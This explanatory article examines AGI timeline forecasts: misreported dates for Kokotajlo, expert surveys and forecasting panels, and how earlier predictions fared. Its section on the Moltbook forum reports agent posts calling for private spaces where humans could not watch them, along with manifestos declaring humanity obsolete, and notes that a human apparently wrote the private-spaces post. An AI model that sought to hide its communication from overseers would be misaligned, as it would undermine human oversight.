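Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* on 12 October that Kokotajlo had changed his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both years are wrong. The 2034 date wasn't Kokotajlo's own forecast and refers to a different milestone.

The error began with the website for a new forecasting model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The site showed dates calculated from Lifland's assumptions unless the visitor changed them. In January several newspapers, including the Guardian, reported these default dates as Kokotajlo's view. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, one of these stories, gives 2034 as the new horizon for "superintelligence". The AI Futures Project uses that word for AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive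 tasks, which is a higher standard than AGI.

Other outlets then repeated the story. The website Capacity still gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence, and so does the body of Voss's article, although its headline gives that date for AGI. Both articles also explain the delay with nearly the same phrase about benchmarks, "real-world integration" and complex dynamics, so Voss was probably reworking an earlier article.

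The AI Futures Project had published a correction in January, saying that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. His median had been 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, despite the title. He had therefore moved his estimate by about two and a half years, while the October headline and text implied seven. The group accepted part of the blame for not displaying its old medians prominently, and it changed the site to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

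By October even the December 2030 figure was nine months old, and the group had published two updates in the meantime. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's date for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter again. The year 2034 appears nowhere in the sequence:

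| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The November forecast produced the opposite headline. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, said that the former OpenAI researcher had changed his position and that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) might arrive next year. A reader of both headlines would think that Kokotajlo had brought his date forward by seven years in a month. The Chinese article is mostly accurate, but its summary wrongly says that the forecast for SAR moved forward by five months. Lifland and colleagues explain that five months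 is how far the speed-up from AI is now ahead of the one in the *AI 2027* scenario, if METR's estimates are right. Kokotajlo's date for SAR moved by roughly a year.

### Moltbook, the forum for AI agents

In early 2026 many people took a flood of machine-written posts as a sign that AGI was arriving. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened on 28 January. Li (2026) reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and that the site was soon receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents discussed whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", a term for runaway technological progress. In a post quoted by the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former head of AI, called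 it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

People were much more involved than the site suggested. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that it found the site's database open to anyone. The records showed about 17,000 humans behind the claimed 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent they liked. Karpathy had shared a post that called for private spaces where humans couldn't watch the agents talk. Business Today (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that a person pretending to be a bot had written it.

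Li tried to estimate how common human involvement was. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at a fairly steady rhythm. An owner who tells it to post breaks the rhythm. Li measured the irregularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

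An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li classified agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced, including the religion and the manifestos, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

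This method can suggest that a person prompted a post, but not that the person wrote it. An agent may also post irregularly because it sometimes finds nothing to respond to. Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. The irregular agents came back first, which fits the theory that people were running them closely but shows only that their owners were paying attention. Another check gave no support, because signs such as promotional language were unrelated to irregular timing. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the site's social networks, takes the more cautious view that public traces alone can't show how much of the activity humans prompted and how much the agents did on their own. Some surprising posts had a basis in fact. In *Best Of Moltbook*, the blog Astral Codex Ten describes an agent's story about its owner that looked invented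 until someone found the owner's own account on Reddit.

The number of posts was an even worse guide than their content. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that the busiest account made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about one every three and a half minutes. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32% of comments until the site intervened.

Moltbook would have been weak evidence about the date of AGI even if every post had come from an agent acting alone. Language models are built to continue writing that includes science fiction and decades of online argument about conscious machines, so a forum for AI agents should produce posts in that style. Researchers at Stanford had already shown in 2023 that 25 characters run by language models could produce believable social behaviour. Moltbook had far more agents, but they were doing something already familiar, which does not show that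 any one agent can do a new kind of work.

### Arguments that readers can check

Forums also contain arguments that can be checked against facts, no matter who makes them or how often people repeat them. *The case for AGI by 2030* accepts that company leaders are probably too optimistic and bases its argument on four sources of progress: larger models, training in reasoning, more computation spent on each question, and software that lets models carry out long tasks. All four depend on rapid growth in spending on computing power and researchers, which the essay says can't continue at current rates much beyond 2030. It concludes that either AI will become able to speed up its own development by about then, or progress will probably slow. It also predicts that if the trend continues, models should manage projects of several weeks by 2028, up from tasks of almost an hour in 2024.

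In April 2025 a sceptic on the same forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would not exist or be imminent. The sceptic objected partly that the debate sounded too much like prophecies of the end of the world, but the tone of a debate, whether apocalyptic or excited, is weak evidence about AGI. The sceptic also made an easily tested point, that models from GPT-2 to o3-mini had scored 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. The sceptic saw no sign of rapid progress towards AGI in those scores.

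A commenter replied that two of these scores were out of date and that only one of the models listed had special training in reasoning. The commenter suggested that scores might stay near zero for a while and then jump within a generation or two of models. Later models did score far higher. The sceptic had written in the same discussion that a high score within a few years would show incremental progress towards AGI, but that even 100% would not show that a system was AGI. By that standard, the new scores refute the argument that progress had stalled, but they do not show how far away AGI is.

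In October 2025 the same sceptic put the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%, arguing that language models won't become AGI and that seven years would be too short to develop a better approach, even if someone found one soon. A commenter replied that today's language models were little more than a research paper or two in 2018, and that seven years later they could pass exams for doctoral students and solve Olympiad problems. The sceptic answered that they still weren't AGI, and that even most people who expected them to become AGI thought it would take at least two more years, making at least nine years from the first paper.

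The answer has some merit, but it doesn't justify a figure below 0.1%. One example isn't enough to establish a minimum, and the next approach would start with far more computing power and better tools, although another commenter noted that many of those tools suit only current methods. Even if the minimum were nine years, that period would begin with the first paper, which may already exist. In 2018, hardly anyone outside the field had heard of the papers that led to ChatGPT.

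## Surveys and forecasting panels

Unlike a forum, where anyone can post as often as they like, a survey has organisers who decide whom to invite, ask everyone the same questions and count each person once. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers and forecasters about AGI. Some respondents think it already exists, while one survey's headline date is 2098. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions.

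### AI Impacts' survey of published researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has run much the same survey four times since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026.

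The survey's main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI because it covers all tasks, including physical work. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

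Most of that change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts also invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, so new respondents may explain part of the jump. New respondents are a less likely explanation for the further five-year change between 2023 and 2024, because the survey used the same six venues.

Only about 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher says that response rates of around 10% are normal for surveys sent to over 20,000 people. To limit bias towards people with strong views, the group pays respondents, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The group also looked up details of people who hadn't replied in 2023, and found that people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less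 likely to take part. Those who did take part expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents did.

The survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Portfolio notes that the heads of those companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert does. If their researchers agree, a more representative sample would have given an earlier date. That date would better reflect what researchers think, but it would not necessarily be a more accurate forecast.

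### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts also asks about "full automation of labor", the point at which people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2024 the 50% date for this milestone was 2098, 56 years later than for high-level machine intelligence.

The forecast date for occupations is later than the date for tasks, but taken literally, it should be no later. Jobs consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every job. Differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts chooses at random who sees most of its questions. AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. Perhaps the word "task" makes people think of writing a report or translating a page, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon's whole working life. The gap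 shrank from 105 years in the 2022 survey to 69 years in the 2023 survey, as the date for occupations moved from 2164 to 2116.

The format of the question also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which a milestone will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and the other half for the probability that it will have happened by each of three dates. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) analysed the raw answers from the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Respondents asked for years typically gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 20 years, while those asked for probabilities typically gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and 50% within 40.

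The difference was even larger for occupations. Respondents asked for a year put the 50% date 70 years away, while those asked for a probability gave a 10% chance within 50 years. Researchers from the same pool, answering in the same month, put the 50% date 20, 40, 70 or far more than 50 years away, depending on how AI Impacts asked.

To combine such answers into a single date, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, which gives a probability for every year. It then averages the curves and reports the year the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski found that the type of curve makes little difference, but other choices matter more. When he combined the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, the 50% date became 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

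The 2073 date comes from merging two sets of answers that contradict each other, and Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, so the 2073 date doesn't correct the 2047 one. His more important finding is that the date for tasks has circulated far more widely than the one for occupations, so many people who have seen "2047" don't know that the same survey also produced a date in the 2110s.

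He also found that an average can hide disagreement among respondents. One large group gives a probability near zero that machines will be able to do all occupations by 2080 or 2100, and another gives a probability near 100%, so an average of 50% would represent neither group's opinion.

### Panels that forecast repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of an 80% chance that AGI exists before 2100 comes from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel answers forecasting questions about AI every month. Its members include scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on world events. The panel answered the AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

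The experts and the superforecasters both put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives by then. Without that assumption, their median is roughly 2057, if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 under the same assumption, or about 20% without it. The superforecasters' conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

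The panel's other answers suggest that it expects rapid progress, even though its median date for AGI is 2050. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, the typical expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The typical superforecaster said 2028. The gap of about twenty years between such a model and AGI reflects how demanding the definition of AGI is. An AI that can do a programmer's full day of work may still be far from beating nine in ten professionals in every desk job at an acceptable price.

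The experts also expect AI to have large effects before it meets that definition. Their mean estimate was a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's impact will be comparable to that of agriculture or greater, compared with about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the second comes from medians. The panel's AGI date could mislead someone who wants to know when AI will transform society.

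LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track changes in their views. In the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast from nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale on which level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. Among these repeat respondents, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were modest, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

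Members of the forecasting website Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time, and the site combines them into a current median, which can reflect a new AI model within days. According to Longterm Wiki, a third-party site that keeps a copy of one of the AGI questions, the forecast date has historically moved earlier as AI has improved. But different people take part at different times, so a change in the median may mean that members have changed their minds or that new members have joined.

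Because the question also requires robotics, the forecast could stay years away even after software had learned to do most desk jobs.

### Questions about the method

Voss reports that in March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey is one of the most quoted, though it gives no date for AGI. Voss presents the 76% figure as support for the view that AGI has moved further away.

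The survey asked whether a particular method would work, so a researcher who says no may expect the missing idea to arrive next year or in 2080. Researchers may also disagree about what counts as scaling up current approaches. Some would include the extra training in reasoning that produced models such as o3, while others would call it a new approach.

In an October 2026 poll, the technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Yet 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. These two groups add up to more than 100%, so at least 18% of respondents, or 19 people, must belong to both. Most of them presumably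 expect the breakthrough soon, since it would be odd to say that AGI exists and still needs one.

The poll is a weak guide to how common these views are. Even a random sample of 103 would put a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way on the 22.3%, and people with strong opinions may have been more willing to answer. The definition was also fairly loose. It required a system to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it hadn't been trained for, but a wide range is much less than all of them.

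| Survey | Date asked | Respondents | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Published AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Published AI researchers | People could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| LEAP, experts | April–May 2026 | AI experts, economists and others | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all desk jobs at an acceptable cost | 2050, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
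| LEAP, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | People with strong forecasting records | The same as for LEAP's experts | 2047, if before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 AI researchers | Scaling current approaches produces AGI | No date; 76% call it unlikely |

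### How much of the spread is real disagreement

Among the AI Impacts and LEAP dates, the largest gap is the 56 years between the answers to AI Impacts' two questions, so new evidence or different samples can't explain it. Different definitions also explain much of the gap between Cybernews' respondents and everyone else. A researcher could say that AGI already exists by the Cybernews definition and still expect high-level machine intelligence in 2042, because today's models are far from doing every human task.

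The assumptions behind a forecast have a smaller effect on its date. Removing the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 moves the LEAP experts' median by about seven years. AI Impacts' respondents also make an assumption, that science will continue without major disruption. LEAP's experts and superforecasters give dates only three years apart, although a panel of AI company staff might differ more.

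The delay before publication is harder to allow for. The AI Impacts date for tasks fell by five years in the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. If it had kept falling at that pace, it would have reached about 2034 by October 2026. But it fell by only two years between 2016 and 2022, and at that pace it would still be about 2041. The researchers who answered in December 2024 might give nearly the same date today or one several years earlier. All the surveys in the table also came before METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, which led several prominent forecasters to expect faster progress.

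People disagree widely even when all these things are the same. In the 2023 survey, one group of respondents was asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years. Their median answer was 30%, but 15% of them gave 4% or less and another 15% gave 75% or more. Some may have read "every task" more strictly than others, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Experts also disagree about milestones that are much easier to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. They all knew which problems were on the list, so most of their disagreement must be about how fast AI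 will improve.

### Opinion and accuracy

A large survey can measure researchers' opinions precisely, but those opinions may still be wrong. For example, if 1,580 people have read the same papers and all underestimate how hard robotics is, averaging their answers won't remove the mistake, and neither will surveying another 10,000 people from the same field.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes we know, and nobody has any for AGI. The review of the field calls this the most important weakness of expert surveys. Results on narrower questions help only a little, and some are discouraging. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that AI Impacts' 2024 respondents expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics around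 2054, but that an AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't yet confirmed the proof. AI Impacts advises people to treat its forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

Agreement between surveys is also less reassuring than it looks. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050. That range includes both the 2042 of AI Impacts' latest survey and LEAP's 2050. But a short version of the paper appeared in 2014, so its respondents couldn't have based their answers on language models like today's, and the match is partly a coincidence. AI Impacts' own 2016 survey gave a date of 2061.

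A survey of experts also adds little for someone who follows AI closely if the experts are reacting to test scores she has already taken into account. She can learn more if they know something she doesn't, or if their answers show that she has misjudged how people in the field interpret the scores.

Surveys are most useful for checking claims about what experts believe. People who think AGI is imminent and people who think it is hype both say that experts agree with them. In the 2023 survey, the typical researcher who was asked to name years gave a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would arrive within five years and a 10% chance that it would take more than fifty years.

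## How earlier forecasts turned out

Until AGI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be shown wrong only once its date has passed. Every forecast that has failed this way was too early, so a list of failed AGI forecasts makes forecasters look too optimistic whatever the true date is. Forecasts about test scores, revenue and jobs can be checked sooner and can turn out too high or too low.

### Failed dates, from Simon to Hinton

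The best-known failed early forecast is from the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such quotations to their sources and thinks this one sounds less extravagant in context. Simon expected people to keep plenty of jobs in 1980, because employers would use machines where their advantage was greatest and leave people the rest, such as face-to-face services. This context softens his economic claim, but his technical claim was still plainly wrong. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat a human champion.

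The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his first date. Some famous failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one basic error, giving Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

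These dates come from people who chose to make public predictions. A 1972 survey of more than sixty British and American computer scientists had different results. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) points out that the median answer, about fifty years, was longer than in almost all later surveys, although the 1972 survey offered few options and some people who meant 35 years may have chosen 50. Fifty years from 1972 is 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Unless ChatGPT counts as having adult human intelligence, about three in five respondents predicted too early a date, and the rest could still be right.

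Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced 95 predictions of human-level AI to single dates and looked for patterns. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 34% gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Non-expert predictions were similar, as were 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise adds nothing on this question, and that new predictions may well share the faults of the old ones. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which does not support the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

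The conclusion about experts came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, so the futurist Ray Kurzweil, for one, appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. Both researchers accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions by field instead, he found large differences. Of the people working specifically on AGI, 54% put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither researchers nor futurists.

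The comparison with failed predictions has a different weakness. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that the comparison is between failed predictions and all predictions, not between old and new ones. A prediction made in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2040 could not have failed by 2012, however wrong it was, so the failed predictions were bound to have short timelines.

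AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that dates in public statements are up to a decade earlier than those in surveys, and that groups selected for optimism give dates about two decades earlier than others. These estimates support assuming a somewhat later date than the one an AGI enthusiast volunteers, but they are no reason to ignore the forecast.

A more recent failed forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do their tasks better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), and Quiroz-Gutierrez puts their average salary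 in 2025 at $571,000.

Those numbers are stronger evidence against the advice than against the forecast. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training people, which also depended on many things outside it. If software made each scan cheaper to read, hospitals might order more scans and need more radiologists for their other work. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that in May 2025 he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects a radiologist and an AI to read most images together.

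### Forecasts of test scores and revenue

In October 2026 Todd, who also wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself.

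| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
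| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize rank | AI Impacts' respondents | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet confirmed |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster was further off than he was. The mathematics result surprised almost everyone. Todd had given a problem of that rank only a 7% chance of being solved by December 2027, because he thought that solving hard exercises with known answers might be much easier than finding something new. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

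Todd gives two reasons why his early numbers were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how scores grow. Suppose a model scores 2% on a benchmark and its successor scores 4% six months later. Someone who adds two points every six months expects 10% two years after the first score, while someone who doubles the score every six months expects 32%. Both rules fit the first two scores, but scores on recent benchmarks have grown more like the doubling rule until they neared the top.

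He chose which forecasts to include, and he grades his own along with everyone else's. His overall finding, that AI progresses faster than people think, also fits the argument he has been making since early 2025. But he reports his own misses with numbers. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey only partly supports his ranking of the groups. Its experts expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks in 2030, while its superforecasters expected this in 2028. Both dates may be too late, because METR's measure reached three hours in April and Todd thinks it is on track to reach six by December. At that pace, it would pass eight hours around March 2027.

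Any scorecard filled in before all the deadlines have passed is also biased. A forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 is shown to be too low as soon as a model scores 40%, but a forecast of 99% by the same date can't be shown to be too high until the date arrives. Forecasts that were too slow are therefore proven wrong sooner than forecasts that were too fast, which is the reverse of the problem with AGI dates. Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 is too high, but it was still open when he wrote.

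A survey in which every question has the same deadline avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
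| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

This group was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one, so not everyone underestimated progress on tests. But they weren't typical forecasters. The organisers recruited most of them through X and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only a year ahead, and the organisers updated the survey with o3's first results, which had just raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%.

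Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by nearly half. Many assumed it would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8 times. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how alarmed the public would be.

*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast anyone has graded, with dates and figures for many separate developments. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, first found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised that figure to about 70–90%. If the pace stayed in that range, a development the scenario dates to April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028. The scenario also predicts that progress will accelerate as AI speeds up AI research, so the delay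 would be longer if that didn't happen.

An average can also hide errors in both directions. According to Todd, *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario was much too fast on the length of tasks that AI can complete in practice. He finds that on real research work inside OpenAI, this length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario projects. Naam's criticism and the 70–90% grade can both be right if models improved faster on tests than at work.

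### Predictions that ran too fast

Company leaders overestimated AI progress, whereas most forecasters underestimated it. AI Forecast Ledger lists three missed predictions for 2025: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman said AI agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human. Amodei's is the easiest to check. Anthropic's own figure for the share of its code written by AI was "over 80%" in May 2026, months after the deadline, and Anthropic uses AI for coding far more than most companies do. Altman's is harder to judge, because "join the workforce" could mean that a few programmers use a coding agent or that agents have changed the economy enough to show up in economic data.

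The Ledger counts one hit and four misses among the five predictions it has settled, but it picks the "loudest" claims, which tend to be extreme. It also counts Hinton's claim about how well software reads scans as a miss based on the number of radiologists. The subjects of the predictions are more informative than the count. The one hit was about a test. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses, including Hinton's, were about work.

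Todd thinks the leaders' errors were small. He argues that someone who expected whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. That fairly describes Amodei's forecast if it is judged by Anthropic's code. It doesn't fit the forecast by Hinton, who was not selling a product and whose longer deadline of ten years has now passed too. It doesn't yet fit Musk's forecast either, because no one has shown an AI that is smarter than any human at everything.

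Forecasts of little change in the wider economy have held up best. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. The commentator Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have clearly been right, but that the growth and job losses expected by those who predicted it would transform the world haven't happened yet.

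Revenue and the share of work done with AI help don't fit this division neatly, because both are measured outside the tests and still beat nearly every forecast. But a company can buy a great deal of AI before its output rises or its staff shrinks, and even $100 billion a year in revenue is small compared with an American economy of about $30 trillion. So far, forecasters have underestimated test scores and sales, and company leaders have expected AI to do people's jobs sooner than it has.

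### Whether errors about tests carry over to AGI

Some forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks should now expect AGI sooner, but others need not. Suppose a forecaster expected models to reach about 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, as Todd did, and expected AGI ten years later, in 2040. Models came close to that score in September 2026, so if she still expects a ten-year gap, she should move her AGI date to about 2037. But she might instead decide that FrontierMath takes less general ability than she had assumed and lengthen the gap to thirteen years, which would leave her date almost unchanged.

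Chess is a precedent for the second response. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, some early AI researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Programs did master chess, but they could do nothing else. Today, the same model that solves the mathematics can also write software and summarise a contract. Its scores are therefore better evidence of general ability than mastery of chess was, though forecasters disagree about how much better.

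In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. If accuracy about benchmarks were a good sign of accuracy about AGI, one group's forecasts should have been clearly better. The two groups scored about the same, with the later-date group slightly but not significantly better. This result isn't conclusive, because it covers only one year and nine out of ten respondents expected such machines by 2040. It does show that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what comes after. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, whose AGI dates are decades apart largely because Erdil thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is.

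The AI Futures Project's forecasters differ in a similar way, although they share the same grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave a date by which they were 90% sure an Automated Coder would exist if nobody slowed progress down. An Automated Coder is an AI that would replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's date was April 2030, Halstead's was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070.

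Critics also question whether the tests measure the right thing. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that METR's best-known chart covers only software tasks and counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds half the time. The objection to the 50% threshold is weaker against Todd, who scored forecasts of the 80% version. But the objection about software tasks applies fully to him, and two more of the measures in his table are mathematics or programming benchmarks. Forecasters who expected slower progress on all three measures were wrong about a narrow part of what AGI requires.

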